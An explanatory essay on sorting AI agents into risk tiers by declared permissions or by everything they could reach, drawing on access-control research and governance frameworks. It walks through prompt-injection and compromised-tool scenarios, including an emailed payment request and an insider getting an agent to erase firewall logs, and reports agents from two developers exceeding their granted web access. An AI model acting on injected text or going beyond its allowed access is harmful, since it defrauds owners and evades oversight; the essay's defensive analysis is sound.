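# Does Classifying AI Agents by Reachable Authority Put Them All in One Class?

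## Permissions, authority and risk tiers

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to carry out tasks by itself. It reads files, opens web pages, sends messages and sometimes spends money. Companies that run agents and governments that regulate them want to sort them into risk tiers, classes of agents that receive the same level of scrutiny and safeguards. An obvious way to sort agents is by what each one can do, which an assessor can determine in two ways. The assessor can list the access rights that the agent's owner has granted, or work out everything the agent could bring about, including what it might get other people and programs to do on its behalf. The list of rights is short and easy to check, but the second method is much harder. A cautious assessor using it may conclude that any agent with an internet connection can reach nearly everything,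 and so put all such agents in one class.

The same gap can exist in an office. Suppose a temporary worker has no key to a locked archive room, but the receptionist has one and fetches any file that anyone asks for. The temp may not enter the room but can read everything in it. If the receptionist starts requiring a signed slip, the temp can then read almost none of the files, even though the same people still hold keys.

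Security researchers distinguish permission from authority. An agent's declared permissions are the access rights that someone explicitly grants it, such as the use of a tool, a credential or an allowed site. Its authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through others that act on its requests.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003), a paper on access control, explains the difference between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a certain system file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Alice is acting as Bob's proxy, and Bob has authority to read the file without ever gaining permission or breaking a rule of the system. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) lists what Bob needs to write to the file by the same route: Bob has permission to talk to Alice, Alice has permission to write to the file,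 and Alice chooses to write whatever Bob asks. A table of permissions would show the first two conditions but not the third, without which Bob has no authority to write to the file.

Authority is hard to compute because whether Bob will ever affect the file depends on the behaviour of everything on the path between them, which in general nobody can predict. According to Miller and Shapiro, an analyst can instead calculate a bound, which gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The analysis counts a step as possible unless something rules it out, so it may overstate reach but should not understate it. Miller's thesis compares a bound that uses only the layout of permissions with a tighter one that also uses what is known about some programs' behaviour. Both are safe, but an analyst who relies on the looser bound will reject many harmless arrangements. Much of the difficulty with classifying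 agents by their reach comes from the same problem.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Miller and Shapiro's example of excess authority is the card game Solitaire. It needs to draw in its own window, take the player's input and perhaps save a game. On the common operating systems of 2003, it ran with all the authority of the user who started it, so it could have searched that user's email and sold the interesting parts on eBay without breaking any of the system's rules.

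The game had access to the email without requesting it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for the right people. On Unix, for example, a program names a file, and the operating system grants or refuses access according to the account the program runs under. The program presents no credential, so it cannot specify which of its rights to use, or on whose behalf.

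*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

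The compiler mistakenly used its own right to the billing file on behalf of a customer who had no such right. This made it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights for someone else. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's having authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's account, with no way to keep them apart. The engineers first tried a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two hats. Hardy prefers capabilities, tokens that each name a resource and carry the right to use it. Under that system, the customer would have had to hand over a token for the billing file and could not have produced one. Miller and colleagues agree that removing ambient authority makes it possible to build a deputy that can't be confused, but a deputy can still go wrong if it tries every capability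 it holds until one works.

Language models are harder to protect than compilers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls them "inherently confusable". Prompt injection is text inside a document or email that a model treats as an instruction. A database can keep instructions and data strictly apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text. David C therefore expects that developers can reduce the risk but may never remove it, and advises them to plan for what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

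*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows one such path through a finance department. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on its own read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The final service can verify who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email started the chain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar attack on a procurement agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access to financial systems. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments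 under the agent's name, so the logs look legitimate. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but they require only ordinary components such as an inbox and a payment system.

In both stories the agent is the deputy. When the question is how far an agent can reach, the agent is instead in the position of the Tymshare customer, and the deputy may be a clerk, a web form or another agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) takes this view of agents inside a company. It replaces the usual question of what an identity can access with the question of what exposure arises when its permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence. The theory treats the result only as exposure, and does not assume that every path of influence gives control over what it leads to.

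### Steps, transitive closure and reachable capabilities

A graph is the usual way to draw such chains. Its points stand for agents, people, accounts and effects, and an arrow from one point to another is a step, a single move by which an agent gains or uses access. The transitive closure is the set of everything reachable from a starting point in any number of steps. If the arrows were direct flights, the closure from Oslo would contain every city a traveller could reach with any number of changes, however long or expensive the trip.

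More formally, let *R* be the relation that holds between *x* and *y* when one step leads from *x* to *y*, and let *R*² hold when two steps do, and so on. The closure is then

*R*⁺ = *R* ∪ *R*² ∪ *R*³ ∪ …

which is the smallest relation that contains *R* and is transitive, meaning that if it links *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it also links *x* to *z*. An agent's closure is the set of points that *R*⁺ links it to. In a graph with *n* points, *n* − 1 steps are enough to get to any other point that can be reached at all, so the sum stops and a computer can finish the job.

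An ordinary graph can overstate what an agent can reach. Suppose a payment needs both a clerk's request and a manager's signature. The graph has an arrow to the payment from each, so the payment appears reachable by an agent that can influence only one of them. *Who Can Make the Action Happen* (2026), a framework for high-risk automated systems, therefore uses a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several points. Overstating reach is tolerable in a conservative analysis. Workflow diagrams can understate it, because they tend to omit the power to change the workflow, such as by removing the signature requirement.

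In AI governance the nearest relative of the closure comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in 2023, start from affordances, the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has available, such as an internet connection. They then separate three sets of behaviour:

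- Absolute capabilities are what the system could do given any hypothetical affordances. A chatbot in cold storage keeps its absolute capability to chat.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances that it could eventually obtain from where it is.

For example, they suppose that GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, so this is not among its contextual capabilities. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator and get the sum right, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability.

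Contextual capability is close to declared permission, but it also depends on skill, since an agent may have permission to use a tool that it cannot operate. Reachable capability is close to authority. Its definition includes whatever the system could "eventually" reach, with no limit on how many moves that may need, what they may cost or how likely they are to work. It therefore covers both a calculator one click away and a service that the system would have to earn money to buy. Sharkey and colleagues want auditing in proportion to a system's capabilities and affordances, with a new audit whenever someone proposes changing those affordances. Proportionate auditing needs a measure of degree, but the definition only separates capabilities that are reachable from those that are not.

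### What a risk tier is for

The European Commission's *Recital 26*, from the preamble to the EU's AI Act, bases the Act's tiers on matching the type and content of the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks that a system can generate. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes this as stricter rules for higher risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tiers also let outsiders compare developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) convened experts on risk tiers because each developer had built its own approach, which made it hard to see the overall risk or tell whose safeguards worked better.

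A classification used for such tiers must separate agents that warrant different treatment, without placing a dangerous agent among the harmless ones. Two assessors with the same facts should also get the same answer. Each requirement is easy to meet alone. Putting every agent in the top tier ensures that no dangerous agent is underrated, but reviewers then can't use the tiers to decide where to spend their time. Sorting by type of application is simple and repeatable, but it can underrate a dangerous agent. The German guide counts customer service chatbots among the applications without particular risks, yet an agent that answers customers may also be able to email the person who pays the bills.

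### Five agents and one payment

This example compares the classification methods on a single event, a company payment sent to the wrong account. A clerk in the accounts department can make such a payment, and the company runs five agents.

| Agent | What it can do | Who reads its output |
|---|---|---|
| File sorter | Sorts files; no network | Only software |
| Invoice reader | Reads invoices and writes summaries; no network | The clerk |
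| Web researcher | Opens any site and submits forms | Only software |
| Support agent | Sends email | Staff and customers |
| General assistant | Makes payments itself, up to $200 | Not needed for the payment |

Each step has a chance of success and a cost.

| Step | Chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any step that declared permissions already allow | 1 | $0 |
| Opening an email account | 0.5 | $0.26 |
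| An email from that account reaching the clerk | 0.8 | $0 |
| The clerk being talked into the payment | 0.05 | $0 |

All these numbers are invented except the $0.26, which is the average US price of one text-message verification for an online platform, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It stands in for the price of an email account.

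The allowed steps include the invoice reader's summary reaching the clerk, the support agent's email to the clerk, and a payment by the general assistant within its limit. The web researcher has no approved way to contact the clerk. To reach the clerk, it would have to open an account through a web form, with help from a purchasable service (one that sells new access or effects for money), and then get a message from that account past the company's filters. Submitting the form counts as part of opening the account, not as a separate step.

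The clerk's decision is a persuasion step, which succeeds only if the agent persuades a person to act for it. The chance of success is set at 0.05 for every agent. This is a simplification that probably understates the risk from the invoice reader, since a clerk who relies on its summaries every morning has more reason to believe them than an email from a stranger.

Each figure is the chance that the step works if the agent attempts it and the earlier steps have worked. It doesn't cover whether the agent would try, which Sharkey and colleagues treat separately as a system's propensities. An attempt could begin with a flaw in the agent or with hidden text in an invoice. The target also doesn't depend on the amount, so $200 misdirected by the general assistant counts the same as a large supplier payment misdirected by the clerk.

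## Classifying agents by declared permissions

Current frameworks for sorting agents mostly start from the access that an owner has granted. An assessor lists the agent's tools, the data it can open and the credentials it holds, applies a rule to the list, and reads off a tier. The simplest rule scores each permission and gives the agent the highest score on its list. If *P*(*a*) is the set of permissions that agent *a* holds, and *s*(*p*) is the score of permission *p*, then

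tier(*a*) = max { *s*(*p*) : *p* in *P*(*a*) }

An assessor can compute an agent's tier in one pass through its declared permissions. Granting another permission can raise the tier but can't lower it. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as one permission and how high to score it.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, argue against scoring tool by tool, because several competing products give an agent the same power to search the web, while one connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, lets it both read code and change it. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, meant for organisations with many agents to govern, scores capabilities, which are actions an agent can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. They list 13, including planning, delegating work to other agents, searching the internet,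 sending official messages to outsiders, making business transactions and running code. The list covers only access the agent already has, unlike the reachable capabilities of Sharkey and colleagues.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws a similar boundary around an agent's "action-space", the range of actions open to it through the tools it may use and its permissions on those tools. IMDA also calls this "authority", which is confusing because in the security literature authority also includes what an agent can get others to do. The action-space depends on whether the agent works only in a sandbox (a sealed test environment), in the organisation's own systems or in outside ones, and on whether it can only read or can also write. IMDA treats autonomy, the agent's freedom to decide how to pursue a goal,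 separately, so an agent with a large action-space may still need a person's approval at every step.

### Four frameworks in use

In version 1.5 of its framework, from May 2026, IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact and lists factors for each.

| Factors that affect impact | Factors that affect likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the domain and use can tolerate | How much of the workflow the agent decides for itself |
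| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems, and who maintains them |
| Reading only or also writing; few actions or many | Whether an outside party provides or operates the agent |
| How easily someone can reverse its actions | Complexity of the whole system, such as several agents handing work to each other |

A permissions list covers most of the factors in the left-hand column but few in the right. It shows whether the agent can open customer records or write to a database, but not how complicated the task is. IMDA lists these factors to weigh but gives no formula for combining them, and it illustrates tiers with schemes that companies have built.

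One of these companies is Dayos, which sells business automation software and uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos therefore assigns tiers to actions, and the same agent works in two tiers. Under the maximum rule, the agent would get one tier, set by the riskiest request it may handle.

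Tiering actions gives a finer result, but Dayos could do it because it knew the types of request in advance. IMDA points out that a computer use agent, which operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, can take any action that a person could take with a computer and browser. Nobody can list every type of request for such an agent in advance.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies link risk to permissions more directly, arguing that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent determine how much risk it can introduce. Their main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, which amounts to one dividing line. They also grade safeguards by the stakes of an action, recommending approval by several agents for moderate stakes and a person's approval as well for high stakes. They want organisations to start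 an agent with little access and widen it in stages, so an agent's tier could change several times in its first year.

Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* has the most conventional scale of the four, with three levels. Stanford staff must classify every AI system before deployment and update the classification as the system's capabilities change.

| Level | Criteria | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
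| Low | Internal information only; low-risk data; read-only actions; no external exposure; easy to reverse | Search tools, spam filters, research chatbots | A self-deployment checklist; the owner keeps reassessing |
| Moderate | Analyses internal business data; informs internal decisions; limited tool use in defined workflows | Customer service chatbots, budget forecasting | Adds monitoring, accuracy tests and a route to a human |
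| High | Tool calls that affect sensitive data; some autonomy across core systems without oversight; actions that are hard or impossible to reverse | Admissions screening, contract changes at scale | Adds human oversight, annual review and a tested kill switch |

An agent belongs to a level if it meets any of that level's criteria, so it can qualify for two levels at once. The invoice reader in the example only reads and summarises, which is a Low criterion, but it also informs internal decisions, which is a Moderate one. Two careful assessors could disagree about its level, though an assessor who always takes the higher level would classify it as Moderate.

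Stanford also places each system in one of three deployment categories, according to where it acts and who is exposed to it. An individual agent assists one person using that person's credentials, an internal workflow agent runs departmental processes, and an external-facing agent deals with applicants, patients or the public. The category records who receives the agent's output, which a list of tools and credentials usually leaves out.

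Khoo and colleagues produce a list of controls, whereas the others assign a tier. A developer declares the system's capabilities on a form, and a central team checks the declaration. The declared capabilities, together with the system's components and design, determine which entries in a register of known risks apply. The organisation then scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, drops those below its own thresholds, and applies controls to the rest. Some controls are compulsory, some are standard, and some are best practice for high-risk systems.

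In one worked example, an agent that searches the web and writes research reports has three capabilities and 38 applicable risks. Ten remain after scoring, and these lead to 17 controls. A coding agent with seven capabilities starts with 48 risks and keeps 25. The difference comes partly from the agents and partly from their companies' thresholds. The research agent's company drops any risk with a likelihood below four, while the coding agent's company keeps those with a likelihood of three. Separate thresholds are reasonable when each company manages its own agents, but they make results hard to compare between companies, and regulators want tiers partly to make such comparisons.

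### The case for acting on permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, give a reason to focus on permissions even if they are an imperfect measure of risk. They are concerned with loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Researchers don't agree on which abilities loss of control would require, what smaller skills make up those abilities, or how much of each would be dangerous. This makes it hard to assess the risk by measuring each model's dangerous abilities and its tendency to use them. Researchers dispute, for example, whether a system that spreads and adapts on its own must be able to copy itself to pose this risk. There is also no accepted way to add up the risk from several abilities that are each below a threshold.

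Stix and colleagues therefore propose that policymakers act on factors outside the model, which they can change now. One is the deployment context, the combination of a use and a setting. Transcribing archives for an army is much less dangerous than selecting its targets, although both are military uses. The others are affordances, as Sharkey and colleagues define them, and permissions, which authorise a system to use its abilities through those affordances. A system may have access to a social media site but no permission to post there, or permission to post but no access to the site, in which case the permission has no effect. Declared permissions cover both affordances and permissions, since an owner who wants an agent to post has to supply the access and the authorisation.

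For each affordance, they advise asking whether the task needs it, considering every action it could enable, and using permissions to limit it as far as feasible. They also advise granting only the permissions the task requires and weighing how much each one reduces human oversight. For instance, an agent that can run any code on a machine can act without its user knowing. They want assessors to repeat the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

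Following the advice to consider every action an affordance could enable takes much more work than reading a list. One example given with this advice is an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, which could allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. That power takes up one line in an inventory, but using it could make the rest of the inventory out of date. If the affordance is internet access, following the advice leads into the analysis of indirect reach.

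Stix and colleagues present restricting agents' permissions as a way to reduce risk now and in the near future. They expect economic and strategic pressure to give agents broader access, because restrictions also make agents less useful. They also think it plausible that much more advanced systems will persuade people to grant them more permissions, or get around the restrictions altogether. Their argument supports restricting permissions, but whether permissions are also a good measure of how dangerous an agent is is a separate question. An owner could sensibly restrict access while using something else to set tiers.

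### The five agents under a simple rule

The company in the payment example could score reading internal material as low, contact with outsiders or free-form email as medium, and moving money as high. Each agent would get the highest score among its permissions.

| Agent | Permission that sets the tier | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| File sorter | Handles internal files | Low |
| Invoice reader | Reads internal invoices | Low |
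| Web researcher | Opens any site and submits forms | Medium |
| Support agent | Sends email to staff and customers | Medium |
| General assistant | Makes payments up to $200 | High |

The rule separates the agents into three classes rather than one. Most reviewers would probably start with a similar order, looking first at the agent that can spend money.

The rule classifies the invoice reader poorly because it is based on the channel an agent uses and not on who receives the output. It puts the invoice reader in the same tier as the file sorter, but the clerk who makes the company's payments reads the invoice reader's summaries, while only software reads the file sorter's output. The support agent can also send text to that clerk, and the rule places it a tier higher because it uses email. A misleading summary could lead to the same misdirected payment as a misleading email.

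The rating also depends on how the assessor describes the agent's work. An assessor who describes the web researcher as reading public pages might rate it low, and would rate it medium only after noticing the forms. The general assistant is rated high because it moves money, although it can move only $200 at a time and the clerk has no such limit. A company could add a threshold for small payments, but would then have to decide how to classify an agent that makes fifty of them.

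### Auditing, stability and control

Still, a classification based on declared permissions is unusually easy to check. An auditor can compare the declared list with the organisation's access records and settle any disagreement by trying the tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, checking it regularly against the agents actually running, having systems refuse any unregistered agent, and logging privilege changes. With those records, an outsider can repeat the classification without estimating how easily someone could fool a clerk, which two auditors are unlikely to agree on.

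The result is also stable. It changes when someone alters a permission or the rule, and both events leave a record that can trigger a new review. Cheaper email accounts or a new filter don't change it. The drawback is that a company could replace the model inside the web researcher with a far more persuasive one and its tier would stay at medium. Stix and colleagues deliberately accept a similar limitation because they doubt that anyone can yet set thresholds for such abilities.

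Above all, the owner can act on the result by changing the agent's permissions. If the company doesn't want a web researcher in the medium tier, it can remove the form-filling tool and restrict the agent to a stored set of pages. It can replace the general assistant's payment tool with one that only drafts payments for a person to approve. IMDA recommends enforcing limits like these through access controls, so that the agent can't call the tool at all, rather than through written instructions. Stanford similarly advises requiring a person's approval for spending, outside communication, deletions and changes to permissions.

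Removing permissions also limits indirect routes. An indirect route has to begin with a step the agent can take itself, and if the agent's environment enforces the declared list properly, the list contains every possible first step. Removing the web researcher's permission to fill in forms blocks the direct use of forms and any route that starts with one, whether or not an assessor has thought of that route. An owner can therefore reduce an agent's reach without first working out how far it extends. This is probably the best argument for the method, but it is about reducing risk and gives little help with ranking the agents that keep their permissions.

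### What the list leaves out

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Suppose the company merges the invoice reader and the web researcher into one agent. The merged agent gets the higher of their two tiers, low and medium, so it is rated medium, the same as the web researcher alone. Yet it can read a supplier's bank details and type them into a form on any website, which neither agent could do alone.

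Adding up scores wouldn't solve this, because an agent with a dozen harmless reading permissions would then outrank one with a single dangerous permission. An assessor could score combinations directly, but the 13 capabilities that Khoo and colleagues list make 78 pairs and 286 groups of three. A short list of known bad pairs is more practical. A pair such as "sensitive data and a way to send it out" would catch the merged agent, but the list would miss combinations that nobody had thought of. Khoo and colleagues count risks from interacting capabilities among the residual risks, which remain after an organisation has applied its controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may chain tools in sequences that nobody anticipated.

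Combinations of permissions can also form across several agents. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over a single all-powerful one. If the company splits its merged agent as advised, it again has one low agent and one medium agent. The split helps if the two can't communicate, but if the invoice reader passes its summaries to the web researcher, the bank details can still leave the company in two steps. IMDA notes that agents which share context and memory are more likely to expose sensitive data. For complex systems it suggests taint tracing, which goes beyond the list of permissions by mapping the paths that untrusted data can take through all the workflows.

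A second gap is the access an agent inherits. Many assistants work under the account of whoever is using them, as Stanford's individual agents do. A form might then record "acts as the user", although the same assistant can open far more for a finance director than for an intern. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than their own, but this still allows an assistant as much access as its most senior user has. IMDA also says existing authorisation systems are built around fixed scopes and single individuals, so they struggle with an agent that serves several people with different rights or creates sub-agents.

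Inheritance also works in the other direction, from the agent to whoever can give it instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical update agent with broad write access to company devices, which it needs to install software patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing a record of suspicious activity. The agent's own tier might be correct, but the classification doesn't show that everyone who can send the agent a request, including other agents, has gained some of its access.

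A more careful inventory can fix part of this problem. The assessor can replace "acts as the user" with the user's actual rights, put the director's assistant and the intern's assistant in separate tiers, and record who may instruct each agent. The company already has this information, but someone has to collect it and update the inventory whenever an employee changes jobs.

Access that an agent gains during a task is harder to deal with because nobody can list it beforehand. Some of these changes happen within the organisation's own systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point to tools that load new software packages while running, and to systems that check permissions only at start-up. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over another company's scheduling component that a customer support agent uses. Because the agent still relies on its earlier authorisation,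 the attacker can reach account functions that should have needed a fresh check. The agencies recommend checking authorisation continuously and forbidding agents to change their own privileges, which keeps the declared list more accurate.

Other changes happen on systems that the owner doesn't run, as in cases that came to light at two AI developers in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its model Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed public and non-public data on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according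 to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

These cases show that agents do exceed the access they were given, even when their developers know more about the models than most owners do. They can't show how often this happens. An inventory of the Medicare agent's permissions could have recorded web access, but not access to the portal's non-public data, which OpenAI had no authority to grant.

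The web researcher in the example has the same gap in its inventory. If it opens an email account through a form on someone else's website, the account won't appear on any list the company keeps. The company could reconcile its registry every night and still find only a medium-tier agent with permission to open sites and submit forms. To include the account in the classification, an assessor would have to ask what the agent could obtain by submitting those forms.

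## Computing everything an agent could reach

To find out what an agent could obtain by submitting forms or writing to people, an assessor can draw every available step as an arrow and follow the arrows. The procedure is short:

1. Start a set that contains only the agent.
2. Find every arrow that begins inside the set, and add the point it leads to.
3. Repeat until a pass adds nothing new.

The finished set is the agent's transitive closure, and a program can find it by examining each arrow only once. If the set contains other agents or people, the assessor counts everything they can do as part of the first agent's reach.

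For the web researcher in the payment example, the first pass adds an email account, the second adds the clerk, the third adds the misdirected payment, and the fourth adds nothing. The invoice reader and the support agent reach the payment through the clerk in two passes, and the general assistant reaches it in one. The file sorter never reaches it, because only software reads its output. So four of the five agents have the payment in their closure.

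Computing everything an agent could reach corrects the mistake in the simple permissions rule, which put the invoice reader in the same tier as the file sorter. But it also puts the web researcher in the same tier as the general assistant, even though the assistant can simply pay and the researcher would have to open an account, get past the company's filters and persuade the clerk.

The search is conservative because it ignores whether the clerk would believe the email and whether the moves on a route could happen in the right order. Ignoring these questions can only enlarge the set. If the graph is complete, the agent can't cause any effect outside the set. But the search can miss everything beyond an arrow that the assessor forgets to include.

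### Systems whose permissions change

The search also relies on the graph staying the same while the agent moves through it. In most computer systems, programs can create accounts, pass on rights and change settings, and each of these actions can add arrows. An analyst then has to consider every graph the current one could become, and there may be infinitely many.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), modelled access control as a table of who holds which rights over what, together with the commands that can change the table. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a given user or program could ever acquire a given right, although algorithms can decide it for some restricted systems. In the proof, the commands imitate an arbitrary computer program, using the table as its memory, and the right is acquired exactly when that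 program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict whether the right will be acquired could therefore predict whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

According to Miller and Shapiro, people often misread this result as meaning that nobody can ever answer the question. It shows that designers can easily write rules that make the question undecidable, but by 2003 researchers had shown that it was decidable for at least three protection systems. Restricted systems still need careful analysis. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the 1976 paper's proof about how hard it is to analyse systems in which each command makes a single change. The error was to treat rights as if they could only accumulate.

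Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the well-known take-grant model in the same year. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, explains that an algorithm can settle the question for this model in time proportional to the size of the system. The model is a graph of subjects, which can act, and objects, which can't, with arrows that stand for rights. A subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that thing holds. With the "grant" right, it can give that thing any right of its own. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights, and there are no other rules.

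Suppose Alice has the take right over Bob, and only Alice can open the billing file. Alice can pass this access to Bob, even though her take right seems to let rights flow only from Bob to her. Bob first creates an empty folder, over which he holds both take and grant rights. Alice uses her take right over Bob to copy his grant right over the folder. She then puts her right to the billing file into the folder, and Bob uses his take right to copy it from there.

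So the direction of the arrows doesn't matter between cooperating subjects. They only need to be linked by some chain of take and grant arrows, which a search like the one above can find. Chains that pass through objects have to meet extra conditions, but a computer can check those quickly too.

The take-grant question is easy because the rules are few and fixed, and because the analysis assumes that everyone cooperates. An agent that can run code, install packages or sign up for services works under rules that nobody has written down in full. An assessor can restrict what the agent may do until the rules are simple enough to analyse, or accept an overestimate.

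### Connections and behaviour

The size of the overestimate depends on how much the assessor knows about the people and programs between the agent and the target. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) defines four bounds on what a program can affect: current, eventual, behavioural and topological. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) restates the definitions and calls the widest bound "maximal". The table applies the four bounds to an agent that sends requests to the payment clerk.

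| Bound | What it counts | What the agent can get from the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Effects of a request made now | Whatever the clerk would do today |
| Eventual | Effects in any state that the real system could get into | Whatever this clerk could ever do in response to requests |
| Behavioural | Effects that fit a description of how the system behaves | Payments that match a purchase order, if the description is "the clerk checks every payment against an order" |
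| Topological | Effects that the connections allow, whatever anyone does with them | Any payment the clerk has the power to make |

Each bound contains the one above it:

current ⊆ eventual ⊆ behavioural ⊆ topological

The middle link holds only if the description is accurate. If the clerk sometimes skips the check, the agent may cause payments that the behavioural bound excludes, so the analysis can no longer reliably rule payments out. The topological bound doesn't depend on any description, but it treats a careful clerk and a careless one alike.

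One example of the difference is a web page in Drossopoulou's *Reasoning for Open Systems*, stored as a tree of nodes in which each node gives access to its parent. Code that has any node can climb to the top and change the whole page. If the code instead receives a proxy, a small program that passes on changes only up to a set height, it can change only part of the tree. Drossopoulou can then prove that the top of the tree is safe without knowing anything about the code. A topological analysis can't prove this, because the proxy itself is still connected to the full tree. The guarantee fails if the programmer adds a method to the proxy that returns the parent node.

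Miller and Shapiro advise using connections alone to reason about possible adversaries, and considering behaviour only for programs that the analyst has reason to believe they understand. In the payment example, an assessor can read the code that limits the general assistant to $200 and rely on that limit. The assessor has much less reason to rely on a language model to refuse a request, since the right wording may change its behaviour. The clerk's reliability is in between, because the company can set a procedure but can't guarantee that a busy person will always follow it.

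Some programming-language researchers want to give behaviour more weight. In *Reasoning about Object Capabilities using Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, Devriese (2016) calls the topological bound "fundamentally insufficient" for reasoning about code of this kind. *A Capability-Based Module System for Authority Control* (2017) defines authority so that it doesn't pass automatically through intermediaries. Under this definition, a module that holds a restricted wrapper around a powerful tool doesn't count as holding the whole tool. This suits programmers who write and check their own wrappers, but an assessor who applied it to every intermediary, including the clerk, would miss most of the indirect routes the analysis was meant to find.

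### A threshold for influence

Another way to keep the closure small is to leave out arrows that seem unimportant, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* does for a company's agents. One of its two conditions for an arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* is that the agents have a point of contact, either a place where *U* can write and *V* can read, or a direct channel between them. The theory treats direct channels as running both ways, because the answer to a delegated task can carry instructions back.

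The second condition is that *U*'s influence potential over *V*, Φ(*U* → *V*), is at least θ, a threshold that the company's security staff choose. The potential measures how far apart the two agents' work is. For a shared resource, it is the largest distance between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read. For a direct channel, the comparison covers all the actions of both agents.

The distance between two resources comes from the company's organisation chart. If the smallest unit that contains both is at depth *D*, their basic distance is 2^−(2*D*+1). This is 1/2 if they share only the whole company, 1/8 if they share a division and 1/32 if they share a department. A factor between 1 and 2 then raises the distance for sensitive resources.

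An agent's effective autonomy is the union of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach:

*E*(*U*) = ∪ { *A*(*V*) : *V* = *U*, or a path of arrows leads from *U* to *V* }

where *A*(*V*) is the set of actions assigned to *V*. In the theory's worked example, one agent writes a feed of market rates and a handoff queue, both within the finance department. Another agent reads the queue and can also read a software signing key in engineering. The largest distance between any two of the first agent's own actions is about 0.055. With the second agent's actions included, it is about 0.219, four times as large.

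Lowering θ never removes an arrow, because if Φ(*U* → *V*) is at least θ, it is also at least any smaller threshold. Every existing path therefore remains, and no agent's effective autonomy can shrink. The company can start with a high threshold and lower it, keeping its earlier findings and perhaps adding new ones.

A laptop can easily find all the potentials for 100 agents with 50 actions each, which takes at most about 25 million comparisons. The results differ between agents. In the worked example, the largest distance within an agent's effective autonomy is 0.875 for two of the ten agents, 0.219 for seven, and zero for one. The company in this example is invented, and for a real one, security staff would have to supply the organisation chart, the sensitivity labels and the threshold.

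Raising the threshold also removes real influence from the graph. In the worked example, an agent that makes release decisions writes them to a queue that the requesting agent reads, but the potential is only 0.014, so the graph has no arrow there. The same could happen in the payment example if the company treats the clerk as another agent, and the invoice reader and the clerk both work only with finance department records. Even with the highest sensitivity factor, the potential is 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625. This is below the worked example's threshold of about 0.219, so the graph loses the arrow and the invoice reader's route to the payment. The threshold suits a company worried about influence across departments, but fraud often requires influence within only one department.

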